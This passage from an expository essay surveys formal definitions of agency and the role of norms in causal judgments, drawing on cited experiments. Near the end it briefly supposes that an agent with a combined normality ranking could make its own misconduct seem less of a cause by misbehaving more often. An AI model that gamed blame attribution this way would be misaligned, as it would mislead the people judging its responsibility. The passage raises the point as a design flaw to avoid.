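If someone secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse will go right and miss it. The mouse could still be an agent, because it had no way to know the cheese had moved. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by imagining many trials. A change to a mechanism applies to every trial, so the mouse can learn about it, and the experimenter observes what the mouse does after learning. A change to an ordinary variable happens in a single trial after learning, too late for the mouse to adjust.

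Many acts that people blame each other for happen only once. Nobody can rerun a poisoning until the poisoner learns what each bottle contains, so the agent has to use its model to infer what the person would have done had they known. That inference is only as reliable as the model. It is still useful because it distinguishes a doctor who would have stopped on learning that a drug was lethal from one who would have continued, though it doesn't settle whether the doctor should have known.

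A person may also realize he is being tested. If Ben expects people to blame him less when they think he is a relay, he could read the notice and press the old button anyway. The guarantee doesn't cover this case unless the model includes his interest in the test's result.

### Judging agency from behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, try to detect agents without changing the environment. They compare two kinds of description of a system's behaviour. A device description gives the system's response to each input, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it reasonably well. They start with even odds and use Bayes' rule to work out which kind better explains the behaviour.

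They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, and the odds in favour of an agent were still nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was difficult enough to reach to make up for the detours.

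Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the target". They regard the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo as agent-like even when it only reacts to the board, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues would generally deny that such a network is an agent once its weights are fixed.

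They make two criticisms of the compression approach. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, its description is already too short to compress. The approach also relies only on what a system actually does, so someone using it can mistake an accident for a purpose, as with the rock in the pipe.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. To allow for imperfect agents, they consider every level of success and, for each one, the most random policy that achieves it. They keep the policy that predicts best. Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Its score is

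0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and a mouse that always runs away from it both score 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options. They score the same because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, not whether the mouse gets the cheese. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence, so it scores lower. In a simulated world with a cliff, an optimal agent scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four did.

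The rock can still score as if it had chosen its size. Suppose a model allows eight possible sizes of rock, and only one blocks the pipe. A rock of that size gets the maximum score, ln 8 or about 2.1. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which the system operated. They suggest that changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate the system's true goals from ones that only happen to fit its behavior.

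Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese can't show it, because every route is equally good. A score of zero would then mean only that the behaviour provides no evidence. They also ask how to tell a mouse that wants this piece of cheese from one that wants any cheese, or one that wants to stop being hungry. An experimenter can replace the cheese with another piece, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it adapts. But each such question needs a new variable, and there is always a finer distinction to test.

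The three accounts require different information from a world model. Orseau and colleagues need a record of behaviour and a description of the surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues also need to know how other policies would have fared in the same environment. Kenton and colleagues need to know how the system itself would respond to a different environment, which is the most demanding requirement and the only one that excludes the rock.

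### Rule or observation?

MacDermott and colleagues raise the more basic objection that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. They describe the same mouse in two ways. In one model, the cheese's location is a mechanism and the mouse's response to it is a change of decision rule, so the procedure finds an agent. In the other, the mouse sees the location and follows the fixed rule "go towards the cheese". Because that rule never changes, the procedure finds no agent, although the causal structure is the same.

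Ben has the same problem. After the buttons are swapped, he either adopts a new rule or follows his old one, which was to read the notices and press whichever button records the vote he wants. The same problem arises for a frozen policy that can read, since it may respond correctly to news about its environment without further training, like the doctor in Richens and Everitt's theorem who moves to a new ward.

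Repeated trials provide a partial answer. Anything that stays the same throughout a series of trials counts as a mechanism, and anything that varies from one trial to the next counts as an observation. But someone has to choose what counts as a trial. The machine's wiring is a mechanism if a trial is one vote, but it is something Ben observes if a trial is a year of votes with many rewirings. An agent that translates its values this way has to record the time scale along with the variables.

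### Who designed the thermometer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this kind of choice is unavoidable. To decide whether a system has agency, an observer must choose where the system's boundary lies, which variables identify the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and consider them arbitrary. For example, an observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

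They rely on Kenton and colleagues to identify the source of a system's actions, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the model includes. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, and a factory uses it to build a thermometer that gives either correct or incorrect readings. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is its utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the reading, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility.

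These results are consistent with one another, but they could lead to different conclusions about what to blame. If the readings are wrong, the thermometer is to blame under a model that leaves out the blueprint. Adding variables to a model can move a decision from one variable to another, whereas adding interventions to a set can only split states. An agent that adopts a more detailed model might therefore find that the new model no longer contains the decision-makers it used to blame.

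The example also suggests when this should happen. The thermometer stops being a decision because all its apparent adaptation came from the designer. Once the blueprint is fixed, the factory builds the same thermometer whatever scale people use. Now suppose a new model adds an advertiser who influences Ben's vote. If Ben would still respond to swapped buttons with the advertisement held fixed, his vote remains a decision, and the advertiser's choice may be another one. Ben's vote therefore loses the label in a more detailed model only if he was passing on someone else's adaptation, which is some reason to blame him less.

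This makes Abel and colleagues' conclusion less damaging than it first appears. Anyone who runs the procedure on the same list of variables, mechanisms and possible changes gets the same answer. An agent can record that list, much as it could record a causal standpoint. But the list uses the old model's terms, so the agent still needs a map to identify the same variables in the new one.

### Agents made of agents

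The procedure also needs much more computation as models grow. With ten ordinary variables and their ten mechanisms, each with only two settings, there are about 100 million combinations of a pair to test and settings for the other 18. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist if one assumes more about the system. In a forum comment, Kenton suggested merging variables when the procedure needs too much computation. He expected merging not to change whether a model contains any agents, though he had no results to show it.

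*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) combines mechanism variables with causal abstraction to study the effects of merging. One of its examples, taken from Kenton and colleagues, is a common design for learning systems in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The detailed model treats these as two agents. The critic's utility is accuracy and the actor's is a high prediction, so neither agent's utility is the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a coarser model, with one agent that maximises the reward, is a strong abstraction of the detailed one. A translator that looked only at the parts would miss the whole system's goal.

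They also prove that some groups can't become agents through merging. Suppose every member of a group follows a fixed rule that nothing else in the model can change, and the coarse model keeps every distinction in what the group observes. In a strong abstraction, the group then can't be a "non-trivial" agent, meaning one whose policy changes with its circumstances. They exclude trivial agents because anything counts as pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well.

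The condition about observations helps prevent us from mistaking a change in a system's inputs for a change in its policy. Suppose a relay votes yes when a light is red and no when it is amber, but the coarse model records only that the light is on. If someone changes the proportion of red lights from 90 percent to 10 percent, the relay's chance of voting yes when the light is on falls from 0.9 to 0.1. In the coarse model, the relay seems to have changed its policy, although its rule is the same.

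Between these cases, collective agency can be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the results by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with always predicting the original level of pollution, these predictions had 95 percent less error when voters were charged for the costs they imposed on others, and 89 percent less when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the error was 9 percent larger. An agent that blames countries for their pollution would have good reason to keep doing so under median voting, but would do better to look at the citizens when a random one decides.

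## Whether judgments of cause already contain norms

An agent that has found the decision-makers in its new world model may still have to work out which of them caused a harm. Under definitions of actual causation, the answer usually depends on the causal structure and what happened. But people's judgments of cause also seem to depend on what is normal or permitted. If so, an agent can't translate the causal facts first and apply its values afterwards, because it needs some of those values to determine who caused what.

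### Same equations, different verdicts

Suppose two fires reach a house at the same moment, and either would have burned it down. Let F₁ and F₂ be 1 if the first and second fires reach the house, and let H be 1 if it burns. Then

H = max(F₁, F₂).

Now suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison, and the victim survives. Let W be 1 if the assassin withholds the poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and S be 1 if the victim survives. Then

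S = max(W, B).

The equations have the same form in both stories, and every variable equals 1. Most people would call each fire a cause of the damage, but they wouldn't say that the antidote saved the victim. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). They take the antidote case from Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007).

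A definition of actual causation that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat the two stories alike. If each fire is part of a cause, so is the antidote. Causal abstraction can't distinguish the stories either, because renaming the variables turns one model into the other, and every intervention on the first then has a counterpart in the second with the same effect.

Another pair of stories has the same problem. In one, an assassin poisons a drink, and a backup would have done so if he hadn't. In the other, two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning, so the first puts an antidote in a drink and the second adds poison only once the antidote is in. If we hold fixed that the backup did nothing, the victim would have survived without the assassin's poison, so the assassin caused the death. If we hold fixed that the second bodyguard added poison, the drinker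 would have died without the antidote, so by the same reasoning the antidote caused the survival. But the second bodyguard would not have added poison without the antidote.

### Adding what is normal

In 2007 Hitchcock and the philosopher Ned Hall each suggested adding defaults to causal models. Defaults are the values that variables take when nothing unusual happens. Halpern formalized the idea in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), and he and Hitchcock later made it more flexible. They rank possible situations by how normal they are, and allow some pairs to be incomparable. In their account, a situation where an event and an outcome are both absent can help show that the event caused the outcome only if that situation is at least as normal as what actually happened.

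For the house, the relevant situation is one with no fires, which is more normal than one with two, so both fires are causes. For the coffee, the relevant situation is one with poison and no antidote. Compared with what happened, it is more normal because the antidote is missing but less normal because the poison is present. The two situations can't be ranked by normality, so the antidote isn't a cause. The assassin's restraint isn't a cause either, since that judgment depends on the same situation, and Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this result especially counterintuitive.

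The ranking also explains why people say that a match caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen. Air without oxygen is very abnormal, so the possibility that oxygen was missing doesn't count. It would count in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen.

People can also agree on the equations and disagree about the cause. Suppose flowers die in hot weather after a neighbour fails to water them. Some philosophers say that only the weather caused the deaths, because omissions are never causes. Others count the neighbour's failure too, and still others count it only if she had a duty to water them. Halpern and Hitchcock represent each view with a different ranking over the same causal model. They think there is an objectively correct set of equations once someone has chosen suitable variables, but they don't expect judgments about who or what caused a particular outcome to be as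 objective.

### Choosing a better model

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, reply that defaults are unnecessary. They suspect that when two stories seem to have the same model but different causes, the model describes one of the stories poorly. They also object that defaults are "close to a free parameter", which lets a theorist obtain whatever verdict she wants.

The antidote case supports them. We can add a variable, N, that is 1 if the antidote neutralises poison. The victim then survives if the assassin withholds the poison or if N is 1. There was no poison to neutralise, so N was 0, and the antidote is no longer part of any cause of the victim's survival. Halpern and Hitchcock mention this solution themselves and call it arguably preferable.

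It is hard to know when to add such a variable. In the forest fire example, a similar addition removed the arsonist's share of the blame. Adding a variable for the poison's neutralisation is easier to defend, because neutralisation is at least a distinct chemical event.

Other cases depend on leaving variables out. If a gardener doesn't water some flowers and they die, people blame the gardener and not the Queen of England, who could also have watered them. Blanchard and Schaffer say a good model includes only possibilities we take seriously, and the Queen's watering the flowers isn't one. Fischer replies in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* that what we take seriously presumably depends on what we think is normal. Someone who thought watering was the Queen's job would leave out the gardener instead. If so, the model still contains norms, hidden in the choice of variables.

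Fischer shows why this matters using a dispute over migrant deaths in the Mediterranean, which rose between 2015 and 2016. The European border agency Frontex argued that rescue missions near Libya had encouraged more dangerous crossings. The research group Forensic Oceanography blamed other changes, such as the supply of seaworthy boats and the involvement of Libyan militias, and treated rescue at sea as the default. If one side leaves a variable out of its model, the other can't tell whether that side thinks the variable makes no difference or thinks changing it is out of the question. Fischer proposes that both sides put every disputed variable into a shared model and use defaults to record their disagreement about norms.

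This arrangement is also better for translation, but it leaves open which defaults to use. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concedes that adding defaults makes a model harder to justify. In *Causal Models and Default*, Nappo (2016) argues that normality rankings are unclear and sometimes predict conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgments are firm. He concludes that no theory of this type can fully account for causation between particular events. Even so, some newer theories keep the distinction between defaults and departures from them, including Gallow's in *How to trace a causal process* (2023), which is based on following such departures.

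### The missing pens

In a 2008 experiment by Knobe and Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups usually take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to take an important message. If either had left a pen, she would have had one.

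*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) reports an experiment in which each participant rated one of two statements from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for the same statement about the assistant.

When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment, the professor's average rating was 4.05, which is close to neutral, and the assistant's was 2.51. In another version, the professor was also allowed to take pens. His rating fell to 3.0, and the assistant's rose to 3.53 although the rules for assistants were the same. Kominsky and colleagues (2015) studied this effect in four experiments in *Causal Superseding* and found that one agent's violation of a norm changes how far people regard another agent as a cause.

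Hitchcock and Knobe think these judgments are useful because they help people identify what to change. One could prevent the problem by stopping the professor from breaking the rule or by making the assistant go without a pen. The first is fairer, and people have it in mind when they name the professor as the cause.

### Are participants just assigning blame?

Participants might call the professor the cause only because they blame him. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people stories in which someone or something violates a norm but nobody deserves blame for the outcome. In one, a pharmacist and a doctor must both approve a drug. The doctor approves it against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. On average, participants rated the statement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery at 3.9, and the same statement about the pharmacist's decision at 2.5. In the other story,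 a machine short-circuits because two wires touch a battery, and only the black one is supposed to. The red wire scored 4.9 and the black wire 2.7. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, found stronger evidence against the blame explanation. They suggest that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives, and that they imagine normal events more often. Let c be the probability that someone imagines the event happening, and a the corresponding probability for a second event. When people imagine the first event not happening, they ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. When they imagine it happening, they ask whether the outcome would have followed even if other things had been different. Averaging the answers gives the event's causal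 strength:

Both events needed: (1 − c) × 1 + c × a

Either event enough: (1 − c) × 0 + c × 1 = c.

Suppose a is 0.5 and breaking a norm lowers c from 0.9 to 0.1. The event's strength then rises from 0.55 to 0.95 if the outcome needs both events, but falls from 0.9 to 0.1 if either is enough. The model therefore predicts that breaking a rule will sometimes make a person seem less of a cause.

To test this, Icard and colleagues used stories such as one in which Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector. The detector needs two people in some versions and only one in others, and Billy either is or isn't supposed to be there. A second experiment replaced broken rules with unlikely events. They recruited 480 people for each experiment and kept the 426 and 370, respectively, who correctly answered questions about the story. The table gives average agreement, from 1 to 7, that the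 event in question caused the outcome.

| Type of norm | What the outcome needed | Event violated the norm | Event followed the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Both events | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rule | Either event | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | Both events | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | Either event | 3.89 | 4.67 |

If blame alone produced these judgments, breaking a rule should never make Billy seem less of a cause. A later study of 1,008 people by Knobe, Icard and colleagues supported two further predictions of the model. But blame may still play a part. In the one story with a good outcome, breaking a rule raised the ratings less, perhaps because participants didn't want to give a wrongdoer credit.

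Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, in *Two types of typicality*, argue instead that everyday statements about causes are closely tied to responsibility and were never purely descriptive. Their own versions of the pen story led them to reject the usual account of how statistical norms affect these statements. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, add that researchers often neglect what the people in the stories know. This matters because someone who expects a colleague to act can also foresee what will happen if they both act.

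The dispute affects what an agent should preserve. If norms are part of the ordinary concept of a cause, removing them changes any value that uses the concept. If they only bias people's judgments, the agent should correct the bias. If people understand "Who caused it?" as "Who is responsible?", the agent should keep the norms but treat them as part of responsibility.

### Translating norms and causes together

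Suppose an agent wants whoever caused the problem to pay for a new box of pens. Its target world model contains only the causal structure, in which the problem occurs if the professor and the assistant both take a pen. Their roles in this structure are interchangeable, so the structure gives the agent no reason to charge one rather than the other. The agent also needs the rule that professors should buy their own pens. That rule is one of its values, so the agent must translate a value before it can identify the cause.

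This circle is harmless if the agent can apply the rule without knowing who caused the problem. It can first find the new model's counterparts of "professor" and "takes a pen", translate the rule, identify the cause, and then work out who pays. Halpern and Hitchcock's account depends on the same order, and they point out that this order fails for a norm such as "don't cause problems".

Suppose this is the only norm, and that if just one person broke a norm, that person is the cause, and otherwise both are. If we assume that only the professor caused the problem, then only he broke the norm, which makes him the only cause. The same reasoning works for the assistant alone, and for both together. Each of the three verdicts is self-consistent, so translating the norm and the causal facts together doesn't determine who should pay. The agent needs another norm that doesn't mention causes, or a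 definition of causation that doesn't use norms.

Where the order does work, the agent can pull a normality ranking back along the state map, as it does with a utility function, and with the same limits. If the new model distinguishes the department's pens from pens that visitors left behind, the translated ranking still treats taking one kind as just as abnormal as taking the other.

The agent should also keep statistical norms separate from rules, even though people seem to combine them. If it learns that most professors take pens, it should update its view of what is common, but it has no reason to change its view of what is allowed. Icard and colleagues describe a study by Roxborough and Cumby in which professors always took pens despite a rule against it, while assistants were allowed to take them but never did. Participants still tended to regard the professor as the cause.

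An agent with only a combined ranking could make its own misconduct seem less of a cause by misbehaving more often. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood put a similar worry to Halpern and Hitchcock, asking whether a neighbour could escape responsibility for dead flowers by becoming known as unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would find the neighbour just as culpable but less of a cause, since the homeowner chose to rely on her.

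Two agents with the same causal model can also have different norms. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which people who opposed abortion and people who supported abortion rights made different causal judgments about acts intended to end a pregnancy. A shared target can include the causal structure and a rule for combining it with norms. Each agent can then supply its own norms, much as it could supply its own standpoint. If the target stored only the final causal judgments, a moral disagreement would look like a factual one.

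Keeping the norms separate also prevents an agent from applying them twice. Suppose an arsonist and a farmer with a permit each start a fire, and either fire alone would have destroyed a house. With the values of c used above, 0.9 for the permitted fire and 0.1 for the illegal one, Icard and colleagues' formula gives the farmer nine times the arsonist's causal strength. An agent that set fines in proportion to causal strength would therefore fine the farmer nine times as much. It could avoid this by treating both fires as equal causes and accounting for the arsonist's crime when it sets the fines.
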